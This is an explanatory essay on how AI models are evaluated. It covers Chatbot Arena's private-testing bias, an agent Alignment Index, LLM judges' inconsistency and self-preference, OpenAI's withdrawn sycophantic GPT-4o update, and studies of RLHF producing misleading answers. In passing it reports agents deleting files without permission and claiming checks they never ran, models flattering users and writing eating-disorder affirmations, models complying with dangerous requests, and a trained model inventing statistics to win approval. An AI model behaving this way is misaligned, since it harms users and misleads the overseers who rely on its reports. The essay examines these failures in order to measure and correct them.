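This is a more realistic worry than the loss of two carefully chosen votes, because some visitors to a free website probably click without reading. The effect on each win rate is modest. A model that careful voters prefer 60% of the time will win 59% of contests if a tenth of the votes are coin tosses. Careless votes should leave the order mostly intact if they are spread evenly across models. A move of five places suggests that many models had similar scores, or that the random votes fell more heavily on some models.

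A five-place fall can therefore reflect a small change in score. Someone choosing between two models should care about the expected win rate, which may barely have changed. The fall matters more to a company that advertises its rank.

Researchers have also shown that people can shift the rankings by voting dishonestly, which is a security problem more than a sign of inconsistent preferences.

### Testing many versions in private

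Even a large number of careful votes can produce a misleading leaderboard if companies choose which results the public sees. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some large developers had tested many unreleased models on Chatbot Arena under anonymous names. Meta tested 27 in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. A developer could release the version with the best private score and leave the others unpublished.

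Part of the advantage is luck. Suppose a company tests 27 equally good versions with 1,000 votes each. The standard error of each score is about 11 points. On average, the highest of the 27 scores will be about two standard errors too high, or 22 points, which is more than the gap between 1507 and 1492. With 16,000 votes per version, the excess falls to between 5 and 6 points. Scoring the chosen version only on new votes would remove this excess, because the luck of the first round doesn't carry over.

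More votes can't remove the other part, which comes from real differences between the versions. Suppose the 27 versions differ in how much Arena's voters like them, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The best will be about 20 points above the company's typical version, and fresh votes will confirm its lead because the voters do prefer it. But they may prefer it for a tone or layout that matters little to people elsewhere. Its rank also depends on how many versions the company tried, so comparing it with a rival's only entry is a poor way to judge which company makes better models.

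Private testing also gives developers data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, compared with 30% for 83 open-weight models combined. In their experiment, training a model on more Arena data raised its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts. The researchers acknowledge that several of them work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

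LMArena disputed both findings in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that it had always published results only for publicly available models. It also pointed out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an LLM judge, so a gain there doesn't establish a similar gain with human voters.

The second objection is sound. The experiment shows that Arena data can help a model on Arena-like prompts, but it doesn't measure how much the model's public score would rise. The first is a good answer to the charge of secrecy, but it doesn't address the bias. If Arena publishes scores only for released models, and developers decide what to release after seeing their private scores, the published scores are a selected sample even if everyone knows about the policy.

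Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every score, including those of private versions, and limiting how many versions a company can test, for example to three at a time. Arena's later policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, partly follows these recommendations. Developers can still test several versions, "subject to our system's constraints", and Arena shares the results with them privately. A version needs at least 1,000 votes. If it is then released, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. Developers whose models appear on the leaderboard before their public release must also confirm in writing that the listed and released versions are identical.

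The fresh votes correct for luck in the earlier scores, provided that Arena bases the final score on them instead of adding them to the old ones. Developers still gain an advantage from choosing among many versions, and publishing the number tested would at least let readers allow for it. Arena also has a commercial stake in its reputation among developers. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue. This is a good reason to want the selection rules made public, though it isn't evidence that Arena favours anyone.

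### The Alignment Index

A vote between two answers is weak evidence of whether a model can be trusted to act on a user's behalf. Someone may be pleased with a finished program and never learn that the model skipped the tests it claimed to have run. In October 2026, Arena introduced an Alignment Index to identify such failures in AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks instead of only writing answers. The index covers unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive completion. Arena compared 27 models across 90,000 real sessions and reported that alignment had improved from one generation of models to the next, but even the leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have made checks that they hadn't.

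This is closer to what most people mean by alignment than a preference vote is. It also changes the kind of error that matters, since the results now depend on whether a labeller correctly recognises a failure. We can't determine that from the sample size.

With 90,000 sessions, each model has about 3,300 on average, so sampling error is small, but labelling error may not be. Suppose one model deceives its user in 1% of sessions and another does so in 2%. If the labeller catches 80% of deceptive sessions and wrongly flags 2% of honest ones, the measured rates are 2.8% and 3.6%. The second model deceives users twice as often, but its measured rate is less than a third higher, and most of the first model's flagged sessions are false alarms. To interpret the Index, a reader needs to know who or what labels the sessions, how often a second labeller would agree, and how the labels compare with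 a careful check of the full record.

Arena doesn't use paired votes for its main agent leaderboard either. That leaderboard, launched in June 2026, uses recorded interactions to estimate how much each component of an agent contributes to the outcome. It is separate from the Alignment Index, which may not be labelled the same way.

Arena did use models as graders in a third agent test, in December 2026. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Arena首份智能体安全榜* (2026), describes how Arena selected 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations and ran each one five times on 15 open-weight models in an isolated environment. Other models then graded whether each response had helped with the request. On average, the tested models complied in about 15% of runs, with a range from 3.6% to 44.2%.

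The average compliance rate rose to 28.8% when a model got five chances at the same request. 凤凰网 presents this as resistance wearing down under repeated asking, but if the five runs were separate, the models had no earlier refusals to reconsider, only more chances to comply. If every request had the same 15% chance of success in each run, about 56% would have succeeded at least once. The actual figure is about half that, so compliance must be concentrated in certain requests or certain models. The most permissive model, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, complied in 44.2% of runs and with 68.3% of requests at least once, when equal chances would have produced about 95%. It therefore seems to refuse some requests and accept others fairly consistently. Some of the variation between runs could also come from the graders, and measuring their consistency would require having them judge the same runs again.

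## Language models as judges in place of people

Evaluators can check an LLM judge's consistency far more easily than a person's. They can run one comparison fifty times, swap the order of the answers or reword the question, without boredom or memory of earlier verdicts affecting the results. LLM judges are also cheaper. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a cost of $77.81 for two models to score 2,000 answers, and estimates that human annotation would have cost $5,000 to $7,500.

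But a judge can still contradict itself, as GPT-3.5 did when it both rated and compared answers in the UCLA experiment.

### Fifty runs of one comparison

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare two answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. The flip rate is the share of runs on a question in which the judge did not give its most common verdict. The judges also scored each answer on its own from 1 to 10.

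| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Average flip rate | 13.3% | 13.9% |
| Median flip rate | 4% | 6% |
| Questions with a flip rate above 20% | 8 of 29 | 8 of 29 |
| Questions on which the verdict never changed | 8 of 29 | 10 of 29 |
| Average gap between the two answers' separate scores | 0.19 | 0.36 |

The averages combine most questions, on which each judge's verdict barely changed between runs, with a few on which it changed often. In the worst case, no verdict appeared in more than 44% of runs. Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of similar quality, and the answers averaged above 9 out of 10, so the judges would probably be more consistent when one answer was clearly better. People facing the controversial kidney choices also departed from their usual choice about 14% of the time, though that was a very different task.

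Yagubyan randomised which answer came first across the 50 runs, so the flip rate reflects both chance and sensitivity to order. Lowering the judges' temperature (which controls how random a model's output is) to zero reduced the flips but didn't eliminate them. The changing order could explain some of those that remained.

The position result is harder to interpret because Yagubyan uses "A" in two ways, sometimes for the answer shown first and sometimes for one particular answer in each pair. GPT-4o-mini favoured A on 21 of 29 questions, which would be unlikely by chance, and GPT-4.1-mini favoured it on 17. If A meant a particular answer in these counts, they aren't evidence of position bias. Anand's finding that a model won more often when its answer came first is clearer evidence.

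Yagubyan also argues that comparisons turn negligible differences into apparent winners, because the answers received almost equal scores when judged separately. That seems right when the judge's choice changes between repeated comparisons. But if it picks the same answer 50 times out of 50, it may be responding to a difference too small to show on a ten-point scale, where both answers score 9.

Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning also changed the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases tested. The two judges agreed with each other on only 76% of questions, a kappa of 0.51. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared three rating scales across six benchmarks and found that the choice of scale substantially affected how well judges agreed with people. Agreement was highest on a scale from 0 to 5.

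Taking the majority verdict over repeated runs reduces the random variation in a judge's verdicts, but it doesn't remove the effect of the wording or the choice of judge, however many runs are used. On average, a majority of 11 runs matched the 50-run verdict 95% of the time. If a judge gives one verdict in 80% of runs and the opposite in the rest, a majority of 11 will differ from its usual verdict about 1% of the time. If the split is 55 to 45, the majority will differ 37% of the time, and the evaluator would do better to report a near-tie.

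Both of Yagubyan's judges are old by the standards of late 2026, and the checks of newer judges are small. In *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 classified how AI agents had broken rules. It labelled 21 transcripts twice, and its two sets of answers matched 86 to 100% of the time, depending on the question. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol checked whether summaries had kept particular instructions. They agreed on 88.8% of 269 instructions, with a kappa of 0.68. In 22 of the 30 disagreements, GPT-5.6 Sol judged the instruction dropped and Claude Sonnet 5 judged it kept, so most of the difference came from GPT-5.6 Sol's stricter standard rather than random slips.

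These are encouraging figures, but the judges were reporting what a text contained. They could be less steady when choosing between two good answers.

### Telling a judge that it chose the other answer

Wu secretly swapped people's chosen answers, and also ran a related test on fifteen LLM judges, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1. Each judge compared 200 pairs of answers from Anthropic's data and explained its choices. Wu then told the judge that it had chosen the other answer and asked what made that answer stronger.

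Nine of the fifteen judges almost always corrected the mistake, accepting it at most 1.5% of the time. The other six accepted it 4 to 33% of the time. Their test was easier than the one people took, because the judge's verdict and both answers were still in the conversation, while people saw only the swapped answer.

In another condition, the experimenter correctly named the judge's choice but pressed the judge to change it. The thirteen judges with usable results gave in at a median rate of 91.4%. Most of them could readily identify what they had chosen, so the high rate reflects deference to a person who disagreed.

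Wu then repeated the calm version after asking the judges for a choice without an explanation. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false statement 1.5% of the time when its reasoning was in the conversation and 51.7% of the time when it wasn't. Wu concludes that judges detect the error by matching text rather than by monitoring themselves. That may be true of DeepSeek-R1, but acceptance rose significantly in only four of the fifteen models. Six were almost perfect with or without the reasoning, and one did better without it.

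Most evaluations start a new conversation for each comparison and record the first verdict, so no one can pressure the judge to change it. A judge may face such pressure when a developer questions it about surprising verdicts or has several models debate an answer. If the verdict then changes, the pressure alone may be the reason.

### One rule or fifty-seven

Evaluators also use judges to check whether a model follows a written specification of how it should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. They can show the judge the whole document or one rule at a time. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* that the two methods often give different results.

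They simplified the Model Spec to 57 rules and had six judges, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, assess 500 conversations. In one, a user asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old. The AI replied that it was generally considered safe and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that this reply broke the rule against giving regulated advice when it was given only that rule, but found no violations when it was given all 57.

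Depending on the judge, verdicts on 65 to 79% of the individual rules showed a statistically significant shift, nearly always towards leniency. When the judges had to give a verdict on every rule and then on the whole list, the overall verdict almost always followed from the individual ones, so they weren't simply adding up their findings wrongly.

Liao and colleagues compare a judge's verdict on a whole list of rules with its separate verdicts on each rule. They call the judge inconsistent when the two disagree, counting a violation of any rule as a violation of the list. Inconsistency rose from 10–30% of conversations with two rules to 40–80% with all 57. Some of this rise would happen even if context had no effect. If a judge wrongly reports a violation 1% of the time when it sees a rule alone, and those errors are independent, 57 separate checks will produce at least one false alarm in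 44% of conversations that break no rules. The shifts on individual rules are better evidence that context matters, because they don't accumulate errors across rules.

The stricter verdict is not always right either. Many of the largest shifts were on rules of style, such as "Be creative" and "Be warm". A judge that sees only "Be creative" may fault a plain answer to a factual question, while one that also sees the other rules may correctly recognize that plain answers are sometimes best. Liao and colleagues had no correct verdicts to compare against, so they could measure inconsistency but not error.

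Leniency is more serious when a rule is meant to be absolute. One such rule forbids the model from pursuing objectives other than those it was given. All six judges were less likely to find a violation of this rule when it appeared in the full list than when they saw it alone. A developer who tests against the whole specification could therefore report good compliance with a rule that the same judge would often find broken if shown only that rule. Training methods usually have judges assess rules one at a time and then combine the verdicts, so a developer may also train a model to one standard and test it against another.

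Liao and colleagues tried three remedies.

- **Changing the prompt.** Requiring a verdict on every rule reduced inconsistency for three judges, including GPT-5.6 Luna, but increased it for two, including Claude Haiku 5.5.
- **Training the judge.** Rewarding the open model Gemma-4-31B for overall verdicts that matched its separate ones cut its inconsistency from 70.9% to 37.5%. Its verdicts on individual rules hardly changed.
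- **Rewriting the rules.** An automated procedure looked for ambiguous cases and revised the rules to settle them. The two best versions made the judge consistent on 18 and 21% of conversations where it had been inconsistent, and inconsistent on 4% where it had been consistent. Both versions said which rules take priority and added exemptions.

The training result shows that a developer can make a judge's verdicts consistent with each other, but it doesn't show that those verdicts then match the specification. Liao and colleagues note that they could equally have trained the separate verdicts to match the overall ones, which would have made the judge consistently lenient. Rewriting the rules does more to address the cause, because people have to decide which rule takes priority. But exemptions can also make a specification less demanding, so someone has to check that the meaning hasn't changed.

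### Steady judges with the wrong scores

In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) found that a judge can be reliable without being valid. Two small open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each scored 300 answers three times, and nine people scored the same answers.

| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the average human score | 0.28 | 0.34 |
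| Average error, out of 100 | 27.7 | 18.6 |
| Average overscoring, out of 100 | 23.0 | 9.5 |

The nine people's scores had an average correlation of 0.97 with one another, so human disagreement can't explain the judges' poor results. But that correlation is extraordinarily high for open-ended answers, and the answers came from a tiny version of GPT-2, a model released in 2019. The study shows that a judge can score consistently but inaccurately, though it is a poor guide to how large the gap between consistency and accuracy is in current judges.

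Stronger judges can have the same problem. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of human rights cases, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro agreed with one another more than with three human annotators. GPT-5.5's ranking was the closest to the human one, with a correlation of only 0.33. Treating agreement among the models as confirmation would have been misleading here.

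Researchers have closely studied one systematic error called self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. It is hard to measure because a strong model's own answer may actually be better. Yang and colleagues tried to separate bias from real differences in quality. They had 20 models answer 100 questions and two other models score all the answers. Each of the 20 then chose between its own answer and others with nearly the same score. The researchers compared how often each model picked its own answer with a baseline from comparisons that didn't involve its own answers.

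Several of the strongest models were good at telling clearly better answers from worse ones but still markedly favoured their own answers. More capable models weren't reliably less biased. Asking the models to compare answers on several qualities separately, instead of making one overall choice, reduced the bias by an average of 31.5%.

These results depend on the paired answers being equal in quality. Yang and colleagues counted two answers as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, but the two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on average when they scored the same answer. Some "equal" pairs must have had a better answer, so choosing it wasn't bias. Three experts who grouped the answers by quality agreed with the method on 79.8% of pairs, which is good for such close cases, but the method may still have misjudged some pairs.

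In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models answered medical questions and ranked all eight answers. All eight ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. Across all eight judges, the leading models GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had mean ranks of 4.30, 4.39 and 4.62. The bias was several times larger than the differences between these three models, so a developer who used just one of them as the judge could easily get their order wrong.

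Evaluators can at least measure such biases and allow for them. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compared twelve judges with human labels, averaging each judge's verdicts over both orders of the answers. On most criteria, most of the judges preferred longer answers more often than people did. The paper measured self-preference by calculating how much more a judge favoured a related model than people did, then subtracting the same figure for unrelated judges. Such a check would be much harder to run on thousands of anonymous voters who each judged only a few pairs.

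### Validating a judge against people who disagree

Researchers usually validate a judge by reporting how often it matches human labels. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, criticise this practice because the raw match rate doesn't correct for chance. Agreement also depends heavily on which humans supplied the labels. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) compared one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with two sets of human ratings. The correlation was 0.55 with ratings from three experts and 0.04 with ratings from five crowdworkers.

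The crowdworkers' average ratings were reliable, but they varied with the article being summarised and not with the system that wrote the summary. The ratings are therefore little help for comparing summarising systems.

People also disagree within a panel, so even a good human annotator won't match the majority every time. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) therefore compares the judge with individual annotators.

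1. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items, and so does the judge.
2. The evaluator sets one annotator aside, say Ann. For each item, the evaluator counts how many of the remaining annotators agree with Ann and how many agree with the judge.
3. The judge's score is the share of items on which it does at least as well as Ann. Ann's score is the share on which she does at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
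4. A statistical test checks whether the judge's score is higher than Ann's minus an allowance, ε, for the extra cost of hiring people. The suggested allowance is 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts.
5. The evaluator repeats this for every annotator and corrects for having run several tests. The judge passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

Suppose that on 100 items the judge does better than Ann on 15, Ann does better on 20, and they tie on 65. Ties count for both, so the judge scores 0.80 and Ann 0.85. If Ann is an expert, the allowance is 0.2 and the judge passes against her. If she is a crowdworker, the allowance is 0.1 and the judge fails, because 100 items are too few to show that a gap of 0.05 is reliably below that limit. A judge that passes is therefore an acceptable substitute within the allowance, but may still be somewhat worse than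 the person it replaces.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets. At least one model passed on each of nine datasets, given the right prompt. None passed on MT-bench, the only dataset in which annotators compared two chatbot conversations. But MT-bench had only 120 items and about two labels for each, so setting one annotator aside usually left a single person to compare with. The result therefore doesn't establish that the judges were worse than the experts on that dataset.

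Preference datasets often have this problem, because many people each label a few items. *AltRA-Test*, published in November 2026, doesn't require the same people to label everything. It repeatedly draws a random sample of items and three human labels for each, replaces one of the three with the judge's label, and measures how much agreement changes. By default, the judge passes if the test can rule out, at the usual 5% significance level, an increase in disagreement of more than a tenth.

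In MultiPref, for example, Krippendorff's alpha for the human labels was 0.28, so disagreement was 0.72 and alpha could fall by about 0.07. Putting in Gemini 3.1 Pro's labels raised alpha to 0.33, while Llama-3.1-8B's lowered it to 0.12.

Across 20 datasets, judges passed the test in 35% of 201 cases with a standard prompt and in 47% when each used its best prompt. The 47% is somewhat inflated, because a judge with up to five prompts has several chances to pass by luck. About 100 items were often enough for the test. In an image dataset with known correct answers, eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

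When human agreement is close to zero, even random labels can pass the test, because there is hardly any agreement for them to lower. The researchers recommend an alpha of at least 0.2, and most of their preference datasets fell below that.

Both tests also reward conformity. Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal judge under their test always gives the majority label, so a judge can score perfectly while leaving out every minority view. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) points out that the usual procedure reduces people's ratings to a single correct one even when several are reasonable, so a judge that gives another reasonable rating counts as wrong.

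An evaluator doesn't have to choose between people and a judge. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends using a small, random set of human labels to correct the judge's average:

corrected average = judge's average on all items + (human average − judge's average on the items people labelled)

A judge might give a model a win rate of 60% on 1,000 prompts. If people also labelled 100 of those prompts, and the model's win rate on those 100 is 61% by the judge's labels but 54% by the people's, the correction subtracts the 7-point difference from 60% to give 53%. This removes any bias the judge has relative to those people, but not a bias they share.

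The number of human labels this saves depends on the squared correlation between the judge's labels and the people's. At 0.5, adding many judge labels can make each human label as informative as up to two. At 0.2, the gain is at most 25%, and the guide advises dropping the judge if the figure is below 0.2. Tiwari's two judges, at 0.08 and 0.12, would both fall short. The judge of the 1,600 summaries would meet the threshold when compared with the experts (0.30) but not with the crowdworkers (less than 0.01).

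## The GPT-4o update that users approved and OpenAI withdrew

People can correct a biased LLM judge only if they don't share its bias. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, after test users responded well to the new version. It flattered people and agreed with them so readily that OpenAI began withdrawing it within days.

### From the new reward signal to the rollback

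OpenAI explained the failure in two posts. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives the details.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, whose relative weights affect how the models behave. The April update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree too much.

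A small shift in weights can be enough. Suppose the main signal takes 1 point off a flattering answer and the thumbs signal adds 2. If thumbs count for 20% of the total, flattery costs the model 0.4 points. If they count for 40%, it earns 0.2. (OpenAI didn't publish the real weights.)

Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations and A/B tests generally looked good. The A/B tests gave the new version to a small number of users and tracked their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers and how they used ChatGPT. The release process included no test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they had no figures to support this. OpenAI released the update and later said that doing so was the wrong decision.

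The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that there was a problem with the model's behaviour. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring an older version of the model on Monday. The updated model had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a case from Bloomberg in which a user posing as someone with an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT wrote them.

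The New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is more critical of OpenAI than the company's own account. According to The Decoder's summary, the version won its A/B tests because users came back more often, and the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone called it sycophantic and warned against releasing it. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. If the newspaper is right, OpenAI overruled the people who had detected the problem. Both accounts agree that the update did well on the metrics despite some experts' reservations.

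The public complaints don't show that most users disliked the update. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so half a million people complaining would have been only one in a thousand. A majority might still have voted for the version that OpenAI withdrew.

### Why more votes would not have helped

If two versions of a model are equally good, but people's taste for flattery raises the new one's win rate from 50% to 53%, collecting more votes reduces the random error but not the 3-point bias.

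| Votes | Standard error | Typical total error | Chance that the 95% interval contains the true 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 points | 5.8 points | 91% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 3.4 points | 52% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 3.0 points | less than 0.01% |

With 100 votes, the evaluator would probably call the result a tie, which is correct, but with 10,000 they would report a clear improvement that doesn't exist.

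Agreement statistics also can't show whether annotators are picking the better answer or the more flattering one. Two annotators who each independently pick the better answer 80% of the time agree on 68% of pairs, and so do two who each independently pick the worse but more flattering answer 80% of the time. The labels are equally reliable in both cases but valid only in the first. A majority vote of 11 such annotators would be right about 99% of the time in the first case and wrong about 99% of the time in the second.

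Methods that weight annotators by how well they match the consensus could make this worse. At OpenAI, they would have given the least weight to the testers who thought something was off.

Real preference data contains evidence that annotators share a taste for answers that agree with the user. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes an analysis by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Answers that matched the user's beliefs were more likely to be preferred, and training against preference models sometimes sacrificed truthfulness for agreement.

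Training can turn annotators' slight preference for flattery into a strong tendency in the model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out conditions under which preference data skews the reward, which then changes the model's behaviour. The formula for the ideal trained model, in which each answer's probability is multiplied by exp(score / β), gives a rough estimate of the effect's size. If annotators prefer a flattering answer to an equally good plain one 55% of the time, the score difference under the Bradley–Terry model is 0.2. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by exp(2), or about 7.4. A model that flattered in 10% of its answers would then do so in 45%.

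### Confident answers and missed mistakes

Flattery is only one way to win undeserved approval. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes. They gave several models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively and persuasively. Crowdworkers marked errors in the answers, and the researchers checked 300 examples of each error type themselves.

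The crowdworkers underestimated the number of factual errors, especially in assertive answers. They also found more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer. Random mistakes made at the same rate on both kinds of answer would have narrowed the difference but not reversed it. The reversal is tentative because the 300 examples were split across five versions of the instructions, leaving only about 60 for each.

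These workers were not careless. Crowdworkers recruited in a similar way for an earlier part of the study passed over 97% of the attention checks. Hosking and colleagues consider their agreement on factual errors good, at 0.64 on Gwet's AC1, a statistic related to kappa.

Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores (0.68). This is weaker evidence of bias, because the cautious answers were sometimes worse. For example, one model told to be cautious was asked for a sloe gin recipe. It replied that it didn't know much about sloe gin and described how to make ordinary gin, which was a good reason to give it a lower score.

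### Evaluators who accepted more wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used tasks with known answers to test whether training for approval makes a model's mistakes harder to catch.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and could consult the passage. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests on it. Both groups earned more for correct judgments. They judged answers from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which.

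The reading model had two versions, one trained with a reward model built on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other with a reward model built on Chatbot Arena votes. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because students in a pilot study had mostly relied on simple tests.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers they accepted |
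|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved in any of the three. In the first row, the readers did worse than chance. The students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so lack of effort doesn't explain the results. One trained model supported its answer about open-access publishing with invented economic statistics, and a reader cited those statistics as a reason to agree.

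Evaluators also shared mistakes in the programming data. Their verdicts correlated at 0.63 with one another but only 0.49 with whether the program worked. If their errors had been independent, the correlation between two evaluators would have been about 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24. Many evaluators probably wrote similar simple tests and missed the same bugs.

It is much less clear what we can learn about ordinary training from the experiment. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the experiment's code. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), but the training code cut them to fewer than 500. GPT-4o classified 86 to 88% of the examples as no longer containing enough information to identify the right answer. The reward models received no passage at all, so they could reward an argument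 for sounding right but couldn't check it against the text.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with Arena-based rewards but gave both models the full passage. They also used a newer base model and had it reason in writing before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again and hid them from the reward model, but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. Wen and colleagues had told them that they limited the information deliberately, to imitate evaluators who lack time to check everything. But a developer who wanted correct answers would be unlikely to hide the passage from the reward model.

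The critique undermines the claim that standard RLHF teaches models to mislead, but most of the findings about people still stand. The readers did have the passage and still accepted far more of the wrong answers. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, so we don't know whether evaluators would also miss the better-trained model's mistakes more often. They accept that optimising for users' feedback has produced misleading models in practice, but distinguish this from training on hired annotators' labels.

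*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern in another setting. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers earned the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. In a marketplace test, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and statements that were true but misleading. This alone doesn't show that the misleading language caused the higher ratings.

### What OpenAI changed

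After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems with honesty, reliability or personality as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would give hands-on testing more weight and sometimes let volunteers try new versions early. In its first post, OpenAI had promised more emphasis on long-term satisfaction and a choice of personalities. Experts told Fortune (2025) that there was no easy fix and that the whole industry had the problem.

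Sycophancy has since fallen by OpenAI's own measurements. According to PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér* (2026), sycophantic answers in targeted tests fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6% with GPT-5. In early measurements of real use, they fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. These figures suggest that OpenAI can reduce sycophancy once it measures it, but they don't show whether it would now hold back a version that users preferred.

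The commercial pressure to please users remains. GPT-5 had a more neutral tone, but The Decoder reports that OpenAI brought back a warmer one because users missed GPT-4o's friendliness. VICE described GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, as chattier again, though its reporter had preferred the neutral version.

### What users' approval is good evidence for

People who like a friendly chatbot aren't making a mistake, and a developer who overrules them for their own good needs a better reason than personal taste. Immediate preferences are evidence of what people enjoy and will choose. They can support decisions about which personalities to offer, and about tone, layout or length when the answers are equally sound. They also help developers find failures because, as OpenAI notes, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

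That defence doesn't apply to the readers in Wen and colleagues' experiment, who wanted the right answer and were paid more for finding it. When they approved a wrong one, their approval didn't reflect their preference. One way to tell the two cases apart is to ask whether people would withdraw their approval if they learned what was wrong with the answer. Someone persuaded by an invented statistic probably would, while someone who likes a warm tone probably wouldn't.

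A user may enjoy hearing that their business plan is brilliant, then regret it after investing their savings. A thumbs-up at the time is good evidence that the user enjoyed the answer but weak evidence that the advice was good. Measuring later helps only if the measure can detect the regret. The New York Times account suggests that return visits did not detect it, since they were also higher for the sycophantic version.

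## How to design an evaluation for inconsistent annotators

Suppose a developer wants to know whether people prefer model A's advice to model B's. A good evaluation design can measure how much annotators' judgements vary and why, though no design will make annotators consistent or stop them enjoying flattery. Some of the safeguards have experimental support, while others are still proposals.

### What to ask

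The developer first has to choose the quality that annotators judge. If the question is "Which answer is better?", one annotator may judge warmth and another how likely the answer is to help a tenant recover a deposit. Two narrower questions would separate these qualities: "Which answer would you rather receive?" and "Which answer is more likely to solve the problem?"

*LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that the preferred option can depend on which narrower question annotators are asked. The study tested an advertisement at four points in a chatbot's answer and asked annotators six questions about each pair of placements. When the advertisement had no "sponsored" label, annotators liked it best late in the answer but thought they would be more likely to click on one at the very end.

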